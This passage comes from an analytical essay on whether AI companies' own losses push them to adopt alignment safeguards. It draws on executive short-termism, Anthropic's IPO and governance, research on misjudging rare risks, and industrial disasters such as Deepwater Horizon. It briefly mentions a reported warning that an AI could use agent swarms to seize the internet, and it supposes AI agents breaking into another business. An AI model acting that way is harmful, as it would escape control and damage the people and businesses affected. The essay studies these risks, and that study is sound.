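Amodei calls Anthropic's version of this idea a "race to the top". The company tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to use competition to make other companies adopt them. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises on his blog thezvi, Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He wrote that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost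 always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

This is the chief executive's own account, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. But recruits could reward safety work that customers don't. An AI researcher choosing between job offers can ask how a company tests for hidden misalignment, a question most customers don't know to ask.

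A promise can spread quickly between companies without a law. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI soon announced it would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, the companies let evaluators in but withheld the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition seems to have done more to bring about the promises than to get companies to carry out the more burdensome parts.

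Mowshowitz also objects that by racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, Anthropic encourages its rivals to run both races. He thinks it could set an example from second place. Anthropic's history gives him some support. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure about starting a race, and so arguably missed the chance that OpenAI took with ChatGPT. Yet by September 2026 Alberto described the two companies as dominating the frontier together. A lead of a few months evidently didn't decide that contest, though a lead might matter more once AI systems can do most of the research.

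Amodei would rely on legislation as well as competition. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, Common Dreams reports. This would legally limit the speed of development, which the White House Accord does not do.

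## Executives' time horizons

Delaying a model costs a company money now, while the disaster the delay might prevent could be years away. Leaders who judge the risk correctly may still give a distant loss less than its full weight, which lowers w in the adoption condition.

### What discounting does to a distant loss

Discounting means counting a future gain or loss as less than the same amount today. At a yearly discount rate r, a loss t years away counts as

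loss / (1 + r)^t

The table applies this to a loss of 100.

| Years until the loss | Counted at 3% a year | Counted at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 87 |
| 3 | 92 | 66 |
| 10 | 74 | 25 |
| 30 | 41 | 1.5 |

In the first section's invented example, a technique cost $200 million and was worth $300 million to a developer that gave the loss full weight. If the disaster is three years away, leaders who discount at 3% a year value the technique at $275 million and adopt it. Leaders who discount at 15% value it at $197 million and narrowly refuse. If the disaster is thirty years away, both groups value the technique at less than it costs and refuse.

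Executives may also care less about losses that would come after they leave. Suppose an executive discounts future losses at 3% a year, has a 10% chance each year of leaving, and bears none of the company's losses after that. She then treats the company's losses as if her discount rate were about 14%. But leaving the company would not protect her from human extinction, so this reasoning applies only to smaller disasters.

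### Evidence that managers sacrifice the future

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) presents a mathematical model of managers who care about today's share price. Suppose a company can add $10 million to this year's profit by postponing some tests, which will then cost $12 million next year. Investors see the profit but not the postponement. If they take the extra profit as a sign of a better business, the share price rises.

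Investors in Stein's model expect every manager to inflate profits, so they subtract $10 million from profits before valuing a company. They would do the same to an honest manager's profits and undervalue her company. Every manager therefore postpones the tests, which wastes $2 million per company even though investors aren't misled.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% would delay a new project even if that meant a small sacrifice in value. To keep profits smooth from year to year, 78% would give up some long-term value, though most of them only a little. The survey recorded what executives thought they would do and did not check their answers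 against their companies' accounts.

Companies often pay executives in shares that they can sell only after a set date, when the shares vest. An executive whose shares are about to vest has more reason to care about the current share price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares and options vested. Companies had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so a sudden lack of good projects is unlikely to explain the slower growth.

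*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) studies a change in American accounting rules that led hundreds of companies to let executives' options vest early. The date the rule took effect for each company depended on when its financial year ended, which has little to do with the company's prospects. After their options vested early, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and sold more shares.

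Some economists doubt that short-termism is a general problem. Steven Kaplan argued in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics had been complaining about it for decades, and that if they were right, it should have lowered American companies' profits by then, but profits were close to record levels. This is a good reason to doubt that short-termism has ruined American business, but it is less reassuring about AI safety, because a company can neglect the risk of a rare disaster for decades and still make high profits.

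A share price also reflects what investors expect many years ahead. If investors learned that a developer's systems were likely to cause a disaster in ten years, the price would fall immediately, and even an executive planning to sell next month would lose money. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice only what investors can't see. Work on hidden misalignment fits that description well, since outsiders can rarely tell how much of it a company does or whether it helps.

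### Founder control and public benefit companies

Executives whom shareholders can't remove have less reason to worry about the next quarter. Google's founders and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have special shares that give them most of the votes in their companies. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, has a more complicated arrangement.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company,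 can elect a majority of the board. The founders keep their votes until about three years after fewer than three of them remain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its leaders considerable freedom to be cautious. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasted this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

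However, the duty to balance these interests does not tell directors how much weight to give each. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the same outlet that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the public can't use it as a mandate. By Mowshowitz's reading in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

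OpenAI's history also suggests that a board's legal power to slow a company down may not be enough, because the board can still depend on investors and employees who don't want it to. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

Anthropic's founders have committed to donating 80% of their wealth, so they would personally gain less from a higher share price. But a founder with ambitious charitable plans might want a high price as much as one who planned to spend the money on themselves.

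### What Anthropic told investors about safety and delay

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. A company that depends this heavily on new models can lose a lot of business by releasing the next one late, although customers might keep using the old one in the meantime.

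Anthropic must also keep paying its bills while it delays a model. *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) reports that the company's filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or about $194 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), or about $184 million a day. Postponing a model doesn't waste all that computing, because Anthropic can use it to serve customers with existing models. But a long delay would be much harder to afford if sales stopped growing.

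Anthropic's prospectus describes some of the losses that misalignment could cause the company itself. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes its warning that Anthropic might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a second warning, that a serious incident involving another company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Both warnings support the first premise, that losses fall on the developer, and the second also shows that a careful company can't avoid all of these losses by itself.

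Investors learned much less about what Anthropic spends to prevent those losses. In a September draft that Reuters reviewed, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety took about 6% of the computing used for its AI research in a sample week in July. Without regular figures, a future cut would be the kind of hidden saving that Stein describes. But eliminating safety work would free only about 6% of research computing, so executives may be more tempted to shorten the wait before a release.

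These warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. Investors were willing to pay for profits far in the future. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public benefit duty, but the final price doesn't show whether they did.

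Going public could shorten or lengthen Anthropic's time horizon. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. But Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the offering, enough to pay for more than a year of its computing commitments at the rate due by September 2027. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares, so the offering mostly raised money for the company rather than letting insiders cash out. Employees made rich by their shares may want to sell later, which gives them a reason to care about the share price until then.

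On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" when training and releasing models to be confident they were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz found the prospectus more guarded. He thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he concluded that the company would not slow frontier development unilaterally. Amodei's promise and Mowshowitz's conclusion are compatible if Anthropic means to delay any model it considers unsafe but otherwise keep up with its rivals.

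There is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a delay. It disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But it did so before it had public shareholders who could react to disappointing quarterly results.

### If the danger is only a few years away

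Discounting future losses has little effect if leaders expect dangerous systems soon. Even at a discount rate of 15% a year, a loss one year away counts as 87% of its full size. Boston 25 News reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that an AI system might be able to use a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet in as little as six to twelve months. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

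A leader who believes these forecasts will probably still be in charge when the danger arrives. If he still turns down a technique whose benefit exceeds its cost, discounting future losses is a poor explanation. He may think that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, or he may have misjudged its probability, which the next section discusses.

Short timelines also affect which techniques are worth funding. A five-year research programme would help little if a company expects dangerous systems in two years, but a monitoring program that works next month could be very valuable. In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If those levels are only a year away, an extra year could double the time available for alignment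 research.

Looking further ahead does not always make a leader more careful, because a patient leader gives more weight to the distant rewards of winning as well as to the distant losses. In Tan's model of a race, the shared catastrophe counts equally against leading and following, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tan notes that the result holds however patient the players are.

### Why a greater risk of extinction can make people less patient

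Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, which reduces their willingness to invest in preventing extinction. Similarly, someone who expects the world to end next year has little reason to save for retirement. A person can still care about what happens to her children after her own death, but extinction would kill them too.

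A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a person discounts at 3% a year and would receive $100 a year for as long as humanity survives. If the yearly risk of extinction is h, that income is worth

$100 / (0.03 + h)

With a yearly risk of 1%, the income is worth $2,500, and eliminating the risk adds $833. With a yearly risk of 10%, the income is worth $769, and lowering the risk to 9% adds $64. The one-point reduction is worth a thirteenth as much in the second case because the remaining risk would probably end the income soon anyway.

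But the paradox depends on how much of the risk a safety technique removes. Halving the risk is worth $357 when the risk starts at 1% and $481 when it starts at 10%. So a person facing greater danger may care less about small improvements but more about a technique that removes a large fraction of the risk. Alignment techniques could be either kind.

### When people will die anyway

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) raises a different difficulty by considering what would be best for people who are already alive, leaving out future generations. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive already faces death and very advanced AI might cure ageing.

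In a simple version of his argument, a person would live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. If she wants only to maximise her expected years of life, she should prefer a gamble on superintelligence to never having it, as long as the chance that it kills her is below about 97%. An executive who reasoned this way could fully understand that a catastrophe would kill her and still want to go ahead.

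That calculation gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. If she discounts future years at 3%, the highest risk she should accept falls to about 31%. At 15%, it falls to about 0.4%, because she would be risking the next few decades for later years that she values very little. Impatience therefore makes her more cautious, whereas it makes a company less willing to pay now to prevent a later disaster.

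An alignment technique also usually presents a choice about whether to wait a little longer for superintelligence, not whether to give it up forever. Suppose the current chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the executive has a 0.5% chance of dying from other causes during the next year. If she doesn't discount the future, waiting a year is worthwhile for her if it lowers the chance of catastrophe to just under 19.6%. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year would need it to fall below 15.8%.

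Even a selfish executive who hopes to live for centuries has good reason to accept a one-year delay that cuts risk by half a percentage point. Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

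## How decision-makers judge rare catastrophes

An executive deciding whether a year's delay is worth a half-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe has to estimate that risk herself, because nobody can look it up. People judge small chances badly, and their mistakes could make a developer either more or less careful than its own stake justifies.

### Fear, rounding down and optimism

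Frightened people tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (2002), by law professor Cass Sunstein, describes an experiment in which participants said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical study that carried some chance of a short, painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the penalty was losing $20 instead, the median answers were $1 and $18, much closer to the expected loss.

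Threshold neglect means treating a risk as zero because its probability falls below some level of concern. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, however, the chance exceeds 1%. Sunstein calls this mistake "probability neglect" too, but a separate name is helpful because it has the opposite effect on behaviour.

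An optimist makes a different mistake. He takes the probability into account but sets it too low.

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it $300 billion, and an alignment technique would halve that chance.

| How the leaders judge the risk | Probability they act on | What the technique seems worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 1%, falling to 0.5% | $1.5 billion |
| With optimism | 0.1%, falling to 0.05% | $150 million |
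| With threshold neglect | Zero before and after | Nothing |
| With probability neglect | Alarming before and after | Perhaps very little |

The last row may surprise readers who expect fear to make people careful. Judging by the median answers about the shock, cutting its probability from 99% to 1% was worth only $3, though the comparison is rough because different people gave the two answers. Sunstein also notes that people will pay far more to cut a risk from 0.01 to zero than from 0.04 to 0.03, and no known alignment technique reduces the risk to zero. A terrified executive might therefore refuse to build the system at all, yet see little point in a technique that would halve the risk.

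The evidence that emotion causes this is mixed. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average answer by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it in gruesome terms, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups responded much less than they should have, since removing a risk ten times as large is worth roughly ten times as much.

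People who build AI are probably influenced more by enthusiasm than by fear. Sunstein observes that people who feel strongly positive about a product are unlikely to think of its risks, even when the risks aren't small.

### Paying nothing or paying too much

In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The probability of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. Bids split in the same way, and the split persisted over 50 rounds.

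This split matters more when the risk is shared. A homeowner who refuses flood insurance mostly harms himself, but if the heads of five AI companies divided like these bidders, the two or three who treated the risk as zero would endanger the others, no matter how much the others spent on safety.

The same pattern appears when more money is at stake. In an experiment reported in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing to insure against a large but very unlikely loss, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. The probability of an AI catastrophe is very vague, so this is a modest reason to expect AI developers to be more cautious than people who know the exact odds.

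Psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found, in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), that people buy more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One possible explanation was that people don't protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. The other was that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so people would rather risk a large loss than pay a small certain one. Later studies found a somewhat weaker effect, according to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure*. If developers behave the same way, they will pay to fix faults that annoy customers every day before they pay to prevent an unlikely disaster.

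Ignoring a small risk can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time or money, so people investigate only when the expected loss seems large enough to justify it. Suppose a developer with $300 billion at stake guesses that a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance. It estimates its expected loss at $30 million, so it won't spend $100 million checking that guess. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is actually $3 billion, but the developer will never learn this because its first guess made the investigation look wasteful.

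A threshold for ignoring a risk that suits one person can also be much too high for someone whose decision affects many people. In Sunstein's example, an individual might sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will suffer the harm. The head of an AI company, like a regulator, makes decisions that affect many people, but may judge the risk as he would judge a risk to himself.

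### Many releases and no catastrophe

Most of these experiments gave people the odds. An AI executive has to judge them partly from experience, and so far her company has released many models without a catastrophe.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two situations in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid before making a choice that counted.

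In one problem with a rare loss, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons.

The students made few button presses, with a median of 15 for the two buttons together across all six problems. In the problem with the rare loss, 12 of the 25 students who learned from the buttons saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as the odds implied took the gamble. Recent results also counted for more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

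In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss Fox and Hadar's objection that the students may have weighed what they saw sensibly but seen too few rare losses. Barron and Ursino argue that small samples don't explain the whole effect. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's review of later research, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, also finds systematic differences between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience.

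The objection makes little difference for AI executives, because their sample is too small either way. No executive can have experienced human extinction, so they are all in the same position as the 12 students who hadn't seen enough losses.

Suppose a company has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 10% risk, the chance of such a record would be only 12%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that large. But if each release had carried a 1% risk, the chance would be 82%, so the record barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model, because most of the earlier models weren't capable of causing a catastrophe.

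Executives also read forecasts and hear warnings from their staff, so they know more about the risks than the students in the button experiment did. But experience can override a written warning. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, those who know the odds prefer the certain loss at first, but switch to preferring the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

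This could help explain why people inside AI companies often worry less than outsiders. Hertwig and colleagues make a similar suggestion about vaccination. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen it happen. The doctors are still right to recommend the vaccine, so giving a rare event too little weight doesn't always lead to a bad decision, but it does when the event is bad enough to outweigh all the times nothing happened.

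A serious incident should make AI companies more cautious for a while. Sunstein notes that more people carry earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the share then declines steadily as memories fade. Caution after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face might fade in the same way if nothing worse follows.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

If people judged risks accurately whenever their own money was at stake, a developer's potential losses would correct many of these mistakes. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this idea on people who helped finance the American housing boom. Average house prices across 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the bankers who packaged home loans into securities had known a crash was coming.

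Cheng and colleagues took the names of 400 such people from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors. The researchers used public records to find which homes each person had bought and sold, then compared these transactions with those of 400 financial analysts who didn't cover home builders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

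A manager who expected a crash would have sold a house, or at least not bought another. The mortgage managers sold no more often than the other groups during the boom, and in 2005 they made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts remained after the researchers adjusted for age and for owning several homes already, but the difference from the lawyers could be chance. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply, than in New York. Over the whole decade, the managers did significantly worse on their homes than either of the other groups.

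So these managers misjudged the market despite having money at stake and professional knowledge of it, rather than knowingly selling a disaster to other people while protecting themselves.

Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't show why the managers failed to see the danger. One possible explanation is motivated belief, which means believing something because it is pleasant or profitable to believe. The managers' careers depended on mortgages, and the researchers cite theories in which wishful thinking spreads through a whole industry. But someone who weighed all the evidence fairly might also have missed the danger. The records also leave out other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves in ways the researchers couldn't see.

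People have the same argument about AI. Some doubt that executives would build something they thought might kill their own families. Others reply that people are good at finding reasons to continue when the rewards are enormous and the danger is abstract and years away. For example, a leader can spend time with people who study what today's models can do and avoid critics who expect disaster. The housing study gives this reply some support, because it shows that people can bet their own savings on a mistaken belief that suits their employer. But dying is much more frightening than losing money on a second home, and that fear might make people check their beliefs more carefully.

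An industry can also be too optimistic even if no one in it is deceiving themselves. Suppose ten people study the evidence honestly, and five conclude that building a powerful AI system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe while the other five conclude the risk is 45%. If only the first five are willing to build it, everyone in the industry will believe the risk is 5%, although the average of all ten estimates is 25%.

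### Executives who put the risk at 10% or more

Some heads of AI companies don't sound optimistic about catastrophic risks. On the Logan Bartlett podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That figure included misuse of AI and conflicts that AI might provoke, as well as failures of the model itself. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going very badly, a much vaguer outcome, at 25%. Musk said at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%, but that he expected the good outcomes to outweigh the bad.

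Altman and Hassabis have been less specific. In May 2023, they and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI but gave no probability.

A leader who sincerely believes the total risk is 25% could still treat the risk of each release as zero, which is the seat belt mistake again. If the companies between them release 100 powerful models and together run a 25% risk, the average risk per release is about 0.3%. People at each release meeting could readily accept that the model in front of them is almost certainly safe, and they could approve all 100 models on that basis.

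The publicly stated estimates also don't separate out the risk from the speaker's own systems. Suppose Amodei thought that misalignment in Anthropic's models accounted for 2 of his 25 percentage points. A technique that removed a tenth of that, or 0.2 points, would be worth $2 billion to a company with $1 trillion at stake. If he acted on that belief and was confident that the techniques worked, the company would adopt even quite expensive ones without a mandate.

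### Why they go ahead

These leaders may go ahead because they expect the benefits to be worth the risk, as Musk's remark suggests. That could explain why a company builds a dangerous system, but it would be a poor reason to turn down safety techniques that cost little money and take almost no time. Someone who accepts a 20% risk for the sake of the benefits should still prefer a 19% risk with the same benefits.

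A leader may also think that most of the risk comes from other companies because he believes his own is more careful. Interviewers could test this by asking him to estimate the risk from his company and from each rival separately, then asking again after something goes wrong. If his company's AI agents break into another business and his estimate for his own company doesn't change, his confidence probably isn't based on the company's record.

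If a decision-maker goes ahead because he thinks rivals would build the system anyway, he should welcome a rule that binds every developer. Amodei, Altman and others supported a general slowdown in September 2026, which fits this explanation, but leaders give up little by expressing such support. Supporting a specific law with penalties, or stopping once rivals had verifiably stopped, would be better evidence.

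Finally, an executive's stated probability of catastrophe may have no effect on what he does. Talking about catastrophe can make a company look responsible to regulators and recruits, and make its product sound powerful. Cheng and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by studying what bankers did with their own homes. That method works poorly for extinction, because an executive who expects everyone to die can't protect himself by selling assets, as a banker who expects a housing crash can.

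The company's own records would be more informative. If its leaders act on their stated probabilities, the documents for each release should estimate the chance of catastrophe, and those estimates should roughly add up to the company's share of the publicly stated probability. Sunstein cites a study in which people making hypothetical business decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities, so the documents may well contain no estimates. The people who approved the releases could then all have agreed with their chief executive's 25% estimate without using it in their decisions.

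## Industries whose operators shared the loss

Companies in other industries have long run risks that could badly harm them and their leaders. Their records show how often an AI developer's own stake might be enough to make it take precautions, and what other conditions are needed.

### What shareholders lose when a plant explodes

A chemical plant that explodes harms both its owner and its neighbours. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, estimated the owners' losses from share prices. They searched news reports from 1990 to 2005 and found 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries owned by publicly traded companies. They compared each company's share price with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market.

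On average, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value over two days, or $306 million. Insurance covers most damaged equipment and lost production, so the fall mainly reflects costs that are hard to insure, such as compensation for injuries, environmental penalties and the prospect of tighter regulation.

Shareholders lost more when accidents were worse. Each death or serious injury was associated with an additional loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with an additional loss of about $1 billion. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, shareholders seem to lose far more than the value of the harm. But accidents that injure more people probably also do more damage of other kinds, and two explosions accounted for about 30% of the casualties in the sample. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna also cite a study of American plane crashes in which shareholders lost only $38,000 per death or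 serious injury, in 1985 dollars.

A company's loss per victim can be very small in a large disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company's shares lost about $1 billion in the first month, more than a quarter of their value. That is about $330,000 per death if 3,000 people died, which is towards the low end of the estimates. Limited liability capped shareholders' losses at the $3.5 billion their shares were worth, however many people died.

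Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an average explosion. Its shareholders expect to lose about $3 million a year, which would pay for some precautions but not for rebuilding the plant. An executive with $10 million in shares expects to lose $1,300 a year. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna conclude that the market gives companies some reason to be careful, but they leave open whether that reason is strong enough.

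### Deepwater Horizon

BP caused six of the 64 accidents, more than any other company, though a large oil company also has more plants where accidents can happen. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. BP's shares fell 2.7% relative to the market within a week, but six months later they were 1% above what the market's movements would have predicted. A single company's share price varies too much to show that the explosion cost BP nothing, but executives watching the price would have seen no lasting penalty.

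On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's shares lost about half their value within ten weeks, and the company put its total cost at about $65 billion, which covered much of the harm to other people. Before the accident, BP could have expected to pay much less, because American law capped a company's liability for economic damage from such a spill at $75 million. BP gave up that protection under heavy political pressure.

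The presidential commission that investigated the blowout found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed to keep oil and gas out. The crew ran a pressure test that showed something was wrong, but they explained the result away. BP had also sent home a team of contractors who could have tested the cement. Congressional investigators estimated that the cement test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours, on a rig that cost about $1 million a day to run.

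The test would therefore have cost BP roughly $600,000. BP itself could have lost $65 billion in a blowout, so the test was worth running if it lowered the chance of one by even 1 in 100,000. But the commission found that BP had no adequate system for checking whether decisions that saved time also added danger, so probably nobody made this comparison. The people planning the well could see what each day of delay cost, while a disaster was only a possibility.

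The regulator did little to correct this. The Minerals Management Service both oversaw offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from it, and the commission found that the agency lacked the staff and expertise to supervise deepwater wells. VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* cites a newspaper report that BP had written to the agency to oppose more regulation, arguing that the industry's voluntary safety procedures were adequate.

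### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

BP's losses fell mainly on its shareholders, so companies might be more careful if their leaders had more of their own money at risk. The 2008 financial crisis allows a test of this. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers 98 large American banks, including investment banks, and has complete data on the chief executives of 95. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay.

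Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake as the dollars they would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%, and compared it with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. After allowing for differences such as the bank's size, they found that a stake nearly five times as large was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no clear relationship with the return.

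This doesn't support the idea that large stakes prevented the losses, though it doesn't prove that they caused them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with more shares took risks that looked profitable for shareholders, including themselves. Shareholders gain from successful gambles as well as losing from failed ones, so owning shares encourages caution only if the owner expects the gamble to fail.

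The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million each on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had the largest stakes in the sample, worth about $1.06 billion and $912 million at the end of 2006. Both banks collapsed in 2008. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no trades that would have protected them against a fall in the share price. Like the mortgage managers who bought second homes, they don't seem to have expected the crash.

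Some economists still blame bank executives' pay. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the view that pay schemes led to excessive risks, which benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had taken large sums out of their banks through bonuses and share sales before the crash. With that money already secured, they could afford to lose the rest, so the losses in 2008 may overstate how much they had to fear.

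An obvious precaution was to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a bank fails. Among the banks for which Fahlenbrach and Stulz had capital figures, those that started with more capital did better in the crisis. Regulators already required at least 4% by the usual measure. All of these banks had at least 5.7%, but the mandate was too low to protect many of them. The US government gave rescue money to 54 of the 98 banks, so taxpayers shared a risk they had not chosen.

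### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear power is much better evidence that companies can protect themselves. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, so the owner, General Public Utilities, bore an unusually large share of the loss. It lost a nearly new reactor, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

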